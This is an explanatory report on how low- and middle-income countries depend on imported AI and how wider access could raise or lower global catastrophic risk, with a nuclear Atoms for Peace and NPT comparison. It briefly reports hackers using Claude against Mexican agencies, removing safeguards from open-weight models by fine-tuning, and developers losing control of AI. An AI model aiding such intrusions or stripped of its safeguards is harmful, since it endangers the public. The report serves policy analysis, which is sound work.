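# Dependence on imported AI in low- and middle-income countries and its effect on global catastrophic risk

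## Who supplies advanced AI and who depends on it

Most countries use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) built by foreign companies. Firms in the United States and China, the chief supplier countries, train most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A handful of firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea design or make the chips that run these models. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, 6.8 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries, those below the Bank's high-income threshold of about $14,000 of national income per person in 2023. Nearly all of these countries are importing countries, meaning that they use AI that foreign firms built and largely control.

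### The layers of supply

A maize farmer in Brazil photographs a diseased plant and asks a chatbot on her phone what is wrong with it. The World Bank uses this example to take an AI system apart. The farmer sees only an application. The application passes her question to a model, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that developers have tuned on text and images. The model runs in a data centre, possibly in another country, and the data centre runs on specialised chips. (The Bank counts the training data as a further layer.)

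Chips are the layer of AI with the fewest suppliers. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make, and each costs $220 million or more. China's Huawei offers an alternative, but *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, puts its 2026 production of AI computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Low- and middle-income countries work at the two ends of this supply chain, some mining the minerals and some assembling and packaging finished chips. Malaysia has gone further than most. After decades of assembly and manufacturing for others, it got its first locally designed 7-nanometre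 chip in 2025, from SkyeChip.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries, rich ones included. The United States also hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count, although the number of buildings is a poor measure of computing power. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI dataset. Epoch AI cautions that these figures cover who owns the chips, not who uses them, since most frontier developers rent theirs. Ownership still matters to importing countries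 because owners decide who may rent.

Importing countries contribute land, water and electricity to this layer, but many have no electricity to spare. The World Bank warns that exclusive contracts between governments and data-centre operators may secure power for the operators while people nearby get more outages and higher bills.

The best-known American developers of AI models are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the best-known Chinese ones include DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The World Bank thinks that few developing countries can expect to build a frontier model of their own any time soon, first because of the cost. The largest American cloud companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds Argentina's yearly economic output. Money alone would not close the gap, because the leading firms collect more users and data and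 attract more of the scarce researchers, and so improve faster.

The judgement seems safe for frontier models and less so for models slightly behind them. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its developers carefully chose and cleaned the training data. Some developers in poorer countries train models from scratch, including Sarvam AI in India and Lelapa AI, whose InkubaLM was trained on five African languages. Others adapt existing models, as with Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. All of these projects aim to serve local languages well, which costs much less than matching frontier models.

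Importing countries hold a larger share of applications than of any other part of the AI supply chain. Wadhwani AI, working with India's tuberculosis programme, built a tool that screens people by the sound of their cough, and a plant-disease tool called Nuru works offline on a phone. But local applications often run on foreign models. The World Bank imagines a developer in São Paulo who writes code with Anthropic's Claude, drafts a report with the French company Mistral's assistant, builds on DeepSeek's model and rents servers from a large cloud provider. Every layer beneath her Brazilian product comes from abroad. Generative models, which write text and code, need the whole supply chain, but a ministry using older, predictive AI to forecast floods or score tax returns may need only a laptop, open-source software and its own data. Governments in lower-income countries rely overwhelmingly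 on predictive AI, so they are currently less dependent on imports than general discussion of "AI" would suggest.

### How much people use it

By April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The World Bank puts the share at 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The gap across whole populations is wider, because fewer people in poorer countries are online. Only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, according to a figure cited in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Price also partly explains the gap in adoption. A paid ChatGPT account cost $20 a month worldwide in January 2025, so a year's subscription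 cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries.

The adoption figures cover one chatbot and are a year and a half old, so they probably understate present use. They also don't show how users are spread across countries. According to the World Bank, more than half the people who used ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Gemini in 2025 lived in developing countries. Suppliers therefore have a large stake in these markets as a group, but in any single low-income country, few people would yet notice if the services stopped. That number will grow as hospitals, banks and ministries build on them.

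### Dependence, and who can watch or stop the use

An importing country is dependent only if its supplier would be hard to replace and can change or end the supply. "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the standard account of how states exploit such dependence. They argue that international networks for money, information and goods tend to develop hubs because newcomers connect where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can observe what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their leading example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange payments across borders. American officials used its records to trace terrorist finance after the attacks of September 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and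 European pressure. To use these powers, a state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can compel the firm running it.

Some layers of AI are much harder to replace than others. Nobody can replace ASML or TSMC soon, so chips are a true chokepoint. Models are easier to replace. At least 94 companies developed more than 250 general-purpose base models between 2018 and 2024, the World Bank reports, over half of them under some form of open licence, and the top places in performance rankings have changed hands several times since early 2025. A country that loses access to one model can often switch to another, though it will lose some quality and have to redo some work. If it loses its cloud provider or its supply of chips, it may have nowhere to run the replacement.

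Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a supplier country could use this dependence to pressure a recipient. It could restrict trade that would otherwise have taken place, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could share a model on generous terms, wait until the recipient's public services rely on it, and threaten to revoke access unless the recipient adopts some policy. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but the second is harder to guard against because the supplier need not be acting in bad faith when it first shares the model.

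Farrell and Newman's two powers also provide a test for any access arrangement (the terms on which a country gets chips, models or services), which is to ask who can monitor the use and who can stop it.

| Kind of access | Who can watch the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The provider, and its government where the law allows | The provider, at any time; its government, by order |
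| Restricted release | The same, and they know each user organisation | The same, and they also choose who gets in |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the model; to some extent the owner of rented computers | The owner of rented computers; the developer cannot |
| Chips on a country's own soil | The operator of the data centre, subject to local law | The operator and the host state; the supplier can refuse new chips and support |

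With hosted access, people use a model over the network and the provider keeps the weights. The importing government can block the service at its border, but it usually cannot see what its citizens ask. It also cannot keep the service running if access is suspended, as happened with two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Hosted access also limits what a government can do about attackers. The World Bank recounts that in December 2025 hackers used Claude against Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data. Anthropic could see the hackers' requests to the model and close their accounts, but Mexico could not do either itself.

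Restricted release is hosted access for organisations that the provider or its government has approved. The provider knows who its users are, so it can monitor them more closely, and applicants must satisfy the provider before they can start using the system.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it. The developer cannot see how the model is used or recall the files, and can only decline to publish the next version. A country that runs the model on laptops or a ministry's own servers is therefore largely independent. But a large model needs many chips, and a country that rents them depends on a supplier again. Dennis and colleagues note that cloud companies can widen or withdraw access at will, and suggest that these companies could classify customers' workloads to detect risky training.

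Chips located in a country are subject to its laws, and a supplier cannot easily repossess them. But if a foreign cloud company operates the data centre, in Nairobi or Jakarta for example, that company can monitor and stop the chips' use from day to day, even if a local court can overrule it. Engineers have proposed putting monitoring devices inside chips, which would let a supplier observe or limit their use remotely. Dennis and colleagues judged in 2025 that this still required substantial research.

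### What suppliers could share

Suppliers may also widen access deliberately. Dennis and colleagues use the term "benefit sharing" for efforts to support and speed up international access to the gains from AI. They group the proposals by what would be shared.

A supplier could share the resources for developing AI, which are computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. This is the most useful kind of sharing for a country that wants its own technology. But the resources work only in combination. Chips are of limited use without engineers, and engineers often move abroad. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Supplier countries are also reluctant to share chips, which they regard as strategic goods.

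Providing access to finished systems is cheaper, and can be done through subsidies, lower prices in poor countries or open publication. Companies looking for customers will do some of this on their own. The main problem with this kind of access is misuse, since a model that helps a laboratory can also help someone who wants to make a weapon. Hosted access lets the provider keep some control, but it brings the dependence just described.

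Money is the most flexible thing to share, because the recipient can spend it on AI or on something it needs more. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. But hardly anyone has a reason to pay. Companies owe duties to shareholders, and governments have a poor record of keeping such promises. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Money alone also wouldn't give the recipient any say over how the technology develops.

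### Catastrophic risk and safety posture

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of serious harm on a worldwide scale. AI could contribute to it if people misuse a model, for instance to build a biological weapon, or if developers lose control of a system that then acts against their intentions. Rivalry over the technology could also help to start a war, or a government or small group could use AI to seize power and keep it. The 2022 ransomware attack that led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency was a disaster for one country, well short of a global catastrophe.

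There is little comparable data on countries' safety posture, meaning what they do to test AI systems, regulate them, respond to incidents and protect themselves from misuse. The World Bank reports that more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. A strategy is weak evidence of safety posture, because it may cover jobs and investment but not testing. Computer security incident response teams are better evidence, because they need staff. High-income countries host more than 500 of these teams, while only six low-income countries have one with recognised international membership. Few countries that import AI have much part in writing international rules for it. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations survey of seven recent international agreements and initiatives on AI, all made outside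 the UN. The G7 members, rich democracies with 9% of the world's people, had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

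## How wider access could raise or lower catastrophic risk

A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a power grid's engineers repair them or help criminals break in, and wider access helps both groups. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger, and about what governments do when a supplier shuts them out. Their views on who should have access to advanced AI fall into five broad positions. These overlap, and one person can hold different positions for different capabilities, such as favouring open release of a translation model but strict control of a model that can design viruses.

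### Five positions on access

Cullen O'Keefe, writing in Lawfare, wants the United States and its democratic allies to share AI in return for safety commitments. His plan, "Chips for Peace", is modeled on "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower promised to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting its dangers. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems (especially with states that would otherwise miss out) and coordinate with one another. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay that builds on the plan, treats the shared benefits as compensation for the burdens of regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also lists shared AI resources among the incentives that could persuade states behind the frontier to join a treaty. GovAI's *Voice and Access in AI* looks for mechanisms, which it calls "safety assurance",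 that let supplier countries widen access without giving up their security.

This bargain works only if the buyer wants the terms and trusts the seller. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop of experts from industry, universities and civil society, casts doubt on both. Many governments do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and promises about catastrophic risk matter little to officials worried about jobs and growth. According to the memo, the bargain is most viable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Most low-income countries have nothing comparable to offer. Enforcement is also a problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks what recourse the other parties would have if a state with sole control of AI development broke its word, and leaves the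 question open.

The best-known case for denying dangerous capabilities comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it, and that they use AI to strengthen their own economies and militaries. It also calls for nonproliferation, or keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors" such as terrorists. This policy isn't aimed at countries like Ghana or Bolivia, but a supplier can rarely tell who in a foreign country will end up using a model, so it may have to refuse everyone outside a short approved list.

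Critics doubt that denying access can work for long. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, whereas an AI model is a file. Chips are physical, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that if algorithms keep improving, more and more of the world's existing hardware will be enough for dangerous work. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that controls on development and diffusion become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they also block beneficial uses. If these critics are right, denying access does little more than delay the risk, though the delay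 may still be worthwhile depending on how people use it.

Advocates of wide exports want other countries to build on American technology before Chinese technology. The Stanford workshop memo suggests that if frontier models pull far ahead of the rest, an American-led "stack" of chips, cloud services and models could give Washington unprecedented insight into other economies and leverage over them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* names securing the American lead as one of the two outcomes that sharing could serve. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) claims that AI is achieving what decades of diplomacy could not. Its evidence is that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. That shows that both governments want American AI, but it doesn't show that they have made peace.

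Exporters also say that if the United States does not sell, China will. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, discussed this claim on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in connection with a reported deal to send hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. Her host objected that China cannot make the chips, and she agreed that the claim is unrelated to what China can supply. Huawei's small output of AI chips supports their view. The exporters' argument is stronger for models, since China's open-weight models are real substitutes. Toner also objected to the customer. The Emirates ban political parties and hold mass trials of dissidents, and selling chips to a government does not by itself make it use them safely.

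Others would publish the model weights. Meta made this case most prominently in 2023, and *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) collects the company's arguments. Meta said that open access lets a community find and fix problems faster. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called closed models considerably more dangerous than open ones. Mark Zuckerberg gave more commercial reasons, saying that openness would spread Meta's influence and help it move faster. Open weights appeal to importing countries because nobody can switch off a model they have downloaded.

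Nobody can take the model back from a criminal either. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of their own choosing. Abungu, Malonza and Adan describe how cheap fine-tuning had become by 2023. One group made a chatbot called Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 of people's conversations with ChatGPT. A stronger model rated the quality of Vicuna's answers at 92% of ChatGPT's. More targeted tests then found that such imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style and much less of its knowledge. Cheap fine-tuning therefore did not reliably make a model more capable, but the objection still holds, because an attacker who removes the safeguards from an already dangerous model needs no extra capability.

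The last position is that countries should build their own capacity, alone or with neighbours. Few governments expect to become self-sufficient. According to the Stanford memo, they want "agency" and will probably combine guaranteed access to foreign models with cheaper domestic ones as a fallback. Middle powers could go further and pool their purchasing power to assemble a "third stack" from open models and varied hardware. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes financing such efforts through AI development funds at the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks.

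However, many national projects lack clear funding and technical staff, and the Stanford memo predicts that Washington may break up a third stack by offering its members separate deals. The effect on catastrophic risk depends on what countries build. A modest model that handles Swahili or Tamil well adds almost nothing to the risk. But a dozen new frontier laboratories would create more places from which someone could steal a dangerous model, and any safety agreement would have to cover more developers.

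### Attackers, defenders and the time to adapt

The simplest way for wider access to raise risk is through misuse. Each new user might be malicious, and each new organisation with access has staff who can make mistakes and computers that intruders can break into. Sharing information about models carries the same risks. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers whether the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, should share what they know with sister institutes abroad. It warns that sharing some kinds of information would make leaks more likely and more damaging.

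Wider access can also lower risk, because defenders can use the capability first. If a hospital in Nairobi has a model that finds flaws in its software, it can repair them before an attacker finds them. The case for giving defenders a head start is strong for cyber capabilities, because one engineer can write a repair that millions of machines can install within days. It is fairly weak for pathogens. A laboratory that learns how someone might alter a virus has no similarly quick way to protect people, since a vaccine takes months at the least.

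Toner's alternative to denial depends on such a head start. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls making the most of "adaptation buffers" a more realistic and less authoritarian strategy. Her interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*, defines these buffers as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when most people can get it. During a buffer, utilities can repair systems and governments can prepare for attacks. Bernardi and colleagues call this work societal adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

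Poorer countries benefit less from the same buffer. A published model is available in Lagos and London on the same day, but Bernardi and colleagues note that adaptation depends on working institutions and on organisations with the money and skills to monitor risks and respond. Most low-income countries have no internationally recognised incident response team. A country with few electrical engineers will also take longer to restart its grid after an attack. A buffer long enough for Germany may therefore be too short for Malawi. A developer that judges a release by its own country's defences will underestimate the harm abroad.

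*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) cites Myanmar as a precedent. The share of people there with internet access rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% by 2020. The new platforms brought information and business, but also hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. Abungu and colleagues expect advanced AI to be more harmful in many poorer countries than in rich ones because of weak state institutions and recurring armed conflict.

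Several points weaken this argument somewhat. Countries can copy some defences, as most of the world copied airport security after September 2001, and they can buy others, although buying protection from a foreign company adds to their dependence. Attackers also have fewer targets in places with few networked systems. India has far more capacity to adapt than the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so "poorer countries" is too broad a category for deciding on any particular release. The argument bears on global catastrophic risk mainly where harm can cross borders, as with an engineered disease or self-spreading malware, rather than where it stays within one country, as with a local blackout.

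Where it does apply, it supports delaying publication of a dangerous capability and giving defenders in poorer countries access during the delay, despite the added risk of leaks.

### An example with invented numbers

The following example uses invented inputs to show how leaks and repairs trade off. Under a restricted release, a developer gives 50 approved organisations a model that finds weaknesses in software. Each organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the model to attackers, so the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. The organisations use the model to repair what they can, which leaves 70% of the world's vulnerable systems unrepaired.

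The developer then considers admitting 150 more organisations, many of them in importing countries. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one leak rises to 1 − 0.999^200, or 18.1%. But the new organisations repair their own systems, and the share of systems left unrepaired falls to 40%.

A rough measure of the year's exposure is the expected share of the year in which attackers hold the capability, multiplied by the share of systems still unrepaired. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that any leak happens on the first day. If nobody publishes an equally capable model, attackers can get the capability only from a leak. Exposure is then 0.049 × 0.70 = 0.034 with 50 organisations and 0.181 × 0.40 = 0.072 with 200, so wider access roughly doubles it.

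Now suppose that another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model after four months. Attackers then hold the capability for the remaining eight months whatever the first developer decides. A leak matters only during the first four months, when the chance of one is 1.7% with 50 organisations and 6.5% with 200. Attackers therefore hold the capability for an expected 67% of the year with 50 organisations and 69% with 200. Multiplying by the unrepaired shares gives exposures of about 0.47 and 0.28, so this time wider access is much safer.

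| Approved organisations | Chance of a leak in the year | Systems unrepaired | Exposure with no open equal | Exposure with an open equal after four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 70% | 0.034 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 40% | 0.072 | 0.28 |

Which policy is better depends on the lag before an equally capable open model appears. With these inputs, the two policies break even at a lag of just under eleven months, and wider access is better at any shorter lag. The lag also determines how much repair the newcomers must do to justify their admission. If no equally capable open model appeared, they would have to bring the unrepaired share down from the original 70% to below about 19%. With a four-month lag, they would only have to bring it below about 68%. Even if each organisation were ten times as likely to leak, the four-month case would still favour wider access, by 0.33 to 0.50.

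The model assumes that repairs are finished on the first day, but organisations take months to install them, and those with the fewest engineers take longest. If the newcomers need six months and the open model is released after four, much of the benefit comes too late. The model also assumes that leaks are independent, although one flaw at a shared cloud provider could expose many organisations at once. It counts a school's website and a dam's controls as one system each. It gives a leak to one criminal group the same weight as a public release, which probably overstates the danger of leaks. It leaves out the chance that an approved organisation misuses the model itself. Finally, it assumes a fixed lag, although governments shut out of a restricted release may finance open models, which would shorten the lag.

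### Rivalry, leverage and concentrated power

When the United States government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, the Stanford memo reports, other countries worried mainly about an American "kill switch" and much less about the dangerous capability behind the decision. The memo predicts that governments that fear losing access will diversify their suppliers and build fallbacks. This has mixed effects on safety. A country with a fallback can keep its hospitals running when a supplier withdraws. But if the country turns to models with weaker safeguards, or funds another frontier developer, it partly defeats the purpose of the original restriction.

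Rivalry between the suppliers is more dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow China's AI companies could trigger a conflict and upend work on a global safety framework. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rivals can already stop one another's AI projects, through actions ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They count on this threat to deter a race for dominance. If they are right, a country that hosts a foreign company's data centre could become a target with no say over what the company trains there.

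An article from the Institute for Law & AI proposes that the United States could ease its AI race with China by sharing each new model, since copies cost nothing and one country's use of a model does not interfere with another's. This proposal concerns the two main suppliers. Most importing countries cannot start an AI race of their own, so their exclusion probably feeds rivalry less directly, through competition between Washington and Beijing to supply them.

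A supplier can reduce risk by using its leverage for safety, for example by cutting off a customer that is building a weapon, but it can also use that leverage in a dispute over tariffs. Importing countries have some leverage in return. The Stanford memo lists scarce minerals, cheap energy, large markets and valuable local data, but warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before suppliers find alternatives. Suppliers' leverage seems likely to weaken in much the same way, judging by the reaction to the Fable decision.

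The last disputed path is concentration. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that frontier laboratories can now alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is mostly about restricting dangerous AI, but it also lists authoritarian control as a major risk of centralising computing power.

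Wider hosted access does little to reduce the concentration of power, because the provider keeps control of the model and can still end the service. Publishing weights, selling chips or building domestic capacity does shift control, but it also makes misuse harder to stop. Selling chips to an autocrat may only move the concentration of power from one country to another. People who fear a permanent monopoly of power more than misuse will therefore prefer open weights to hosted access. The sources contain little evidence on how likely either outcome is, which is one reason well-informed people still disagree so strongly.

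### What influence importing countries have

Abungu, Malonza and Adan argue that some importing countries could affect whether a catastrophe happens, although most contributors to this debate treat these countries as recipients of other people's decisions. They are concerned about AI that outperforms the best humans at important tasks, makes its own plans and pursues goals that conflict with human values. They make four claims, three about how developers build models and one about international rules.

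The paper first considers where AI models are trained. In 2023 India had 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and the best of them, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Foreign cloud companies were also building in India, where Amazon and Microsoft had each announced more than a gigawatt of data centres over ten years. The government of a country with such sites could regulate what happens in them. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 in the United States, where it is based. The argument that countries like India could regulate frontier training looks weaker now. The paper assumed that 10 megawatts was enough to train the most capable models, and frontier training now uses far more. Most new computing power has also gone to the United States and China.

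In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Much of this rating and related data labelling goes to poorer countries. Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, reportedly paid workers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu, Malonza and Adan also suggest that host countries raise minimum wages and taxes on the industry, which would make highly capable AI more expensive to build. They concede that rich companies might just pay the extra cost. Another problem is that this training also makes models better behaved, and a company facing higher costs might do less of it. The company might also move the work elsewhere or have another model do the rating, a method Anthropic had already published in 2022.

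The claim about fine-tuning has held up better. In one count, developers in India contributed 24.2% of the AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 14% from the United States. If companies publish the weights of very capable models, such developers could produce dangerous variants, and only their own government could regulate them directly. The authors propose that developers who fine-tune the most advanced models assess and report the risks, and seek approval before releasing variants with severe risks. They admit that few poorer countries have regulators capable of this. They think India might, because it manages to monitor tax compliance when that is a high enough priority. Their other main example, Singapore, is a high-income country, so it provides little evidence about poorer ones.

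The final claim rests on two historical cases. In 2001, with HIV/AIDS spreading, African states and their allies asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to put public health ahead of drug patents. That November, WTO members confirmed that governments could license cheaper copies of patented medicines without the patent owner's consent, and in 2003 they allowed countries without adequate factories to import the copies. At the 2015 Paris climate talks, India led developing countries in demanding lighter obligations than rich countries accepted, and they largely got them.

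These cases show that coalitions of poorer countries can change international rules, but both coalitions won more freedom for their own members. To reduce catastrophic risk from AI, a coalition would have to win tighter limits on the United States and China, or accept limits on itself. South Africa's campaign for nuclear disarmament is a closer precedent, though South Africa had first dismantled its own nuclear weapons.

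Abungu, Malonza and Adan acknowledge that this influence could also do harm. If governments believe that highly capable AI is essential to their development, they may push for weaker international rules and relax their own data and labour laws to attract developers. They recommend bringing these countries into negotiations from the start and briefing their officials on the risks. Three years later, according to Stanford FSI, arguments about AI sovereignty in emerging economies are still mainly about dependence and market power, and rarely mention shared catastrophic risks.

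## Nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

Several proposals to trade AI for safety commitments, including "Chips for Peace", borrow from an older bargain over nuclear technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to build them and agreed to let inspectors check. In return, countries with advanced nuclear industries would help them use the technology for electricity, medicine and farming. Critics in supplier countries argue that this help made it easier for some governments to start developing a bomb. Importing countries complain that suppliers keep adding conditions.

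### The terms of the bargain

The United States tried to keep its nuclear knowledge secret after 1945, but the Soviet Union and Britain soon built their own bombs. In his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower offered instead to share civilian technology under international control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012) describes the agency's purpose as reducing countries' incentives to pursue nuclear weapons. The IAEA promotes civilian uses through "technical cooperation", which means equipment, training and advice, mostly for poorer members. In 2010 it spent $114 million on 890 such projects. It also runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting that show whether a country has diverted nuclear material from civilian sites.

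The accounting works because a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and a practical warhead needs uranium enriched to at least 80%. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium, as a significant quantity, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy in a country's records should worry them.

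The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), in force since 1970, turned these arrangements into a general rule. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised not to help others get them. Under Article II, all other members give up nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards, and a country that joins today has 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring its safeguards agreement into force. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination".

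Article IV does not mention particular technologies, and this has caused trouble ever since. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used fuel, and that plutonium can go into either reactor fuel or a bomb. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) claims a right to the full fuel cycle and complains that a group of states has hampered that right or attached irrelevant conditions to it.

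The IAEA cannot punish violators itself. Its board can only report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Importing countries are represented on the board. Thirteen of its 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22, taking regional balance into account.

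### CIRUS and the suppliers' response

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. The reactor, known as CIRUS, started up near Bombay in 1960. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, which India could produce itself, and such reactors are especially good at making plutonium. India promised both suppliers that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. But the IAEA did not yet exist when they made the deal, and nobody inspected the reactor afterwards.

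India then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and in May 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which sounded more plausible then than it does now because both superpowers had studied using nuclear explosions for mining and digging canals. India had never joined the NPT, so it had broken no treaty, and its contracts did not define "peaceful". Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but could not take the reactor back, and CIRUS ran until 2010.

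Within a year, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, were meeting in London to coordinate their exports. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to hold back enrichment and reprocessing technology, and the IAEA stopped providing that technology in 1977. The American government also pressed other suppliers over planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing plants to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In every case it blocked the sale at least partly or won stricter safeguards. From 1978 the United States sold nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear sites, including those built without American help. The Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992, 18 years after the Indian test.

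Some later agreements go further. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes how the United Arab Emirates in 2009, and later Taiwan, gave up making nuclear fuel altogether in return for American cooperation. By contrast, the Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 rule in 2008, so India could import civilian technology while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT. India's large market and useful strategic position won it terms that few other importing countries could hope for.

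### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

CIRUS shows that civilian help can contribute to a bomb, but not how often this happens. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used civilian nuclear cooperation agreements to test the connection across countries. He found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire weapons, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for training scientists and supplying research reactors, the kind of help India received. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

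Suppliers do not choose their customers at random, which makes the effect of their help hard to isolate. Fuhrmann's companion study of more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), found that suppliers favour their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. A country with dangerous neighbours may therefore attract nuclear help and want nuclear weapons for the same reason. Researchers can adjust for past conflicts and rivalries, but not for what a government privately intends. An agreement is also only a rough measure of help, since many countries signed one and built nothing.

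Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counted only "sensitive" assistance: help with building weapons, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants, but not the supply of reactors. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance. In data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, receiving it raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%.

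These large numbers come from very few cases. Nine countries acquired the bomb in that period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance first. Given Kroenig's standard error, the true figure behind his eightfold estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about two to 28. Dropping each of the three countries in turn did not change his result, though.

In 1958, for example, Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then provided a large reactor, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design, and by 1967 Israel had assembled a weapon. But France was helping a government that wanted the bomb. Kroenig also compared recipients with similar countries that had received no help, which raised the estimated increase to more than 1,200%. He could match the countries on wealth, rivalries and alliances, but not on how badly their leaders wanted nuclear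 weapons. His study is therefore good evidence that sensitive help makes countries more likely to succeed in building nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence that it makes them want to.

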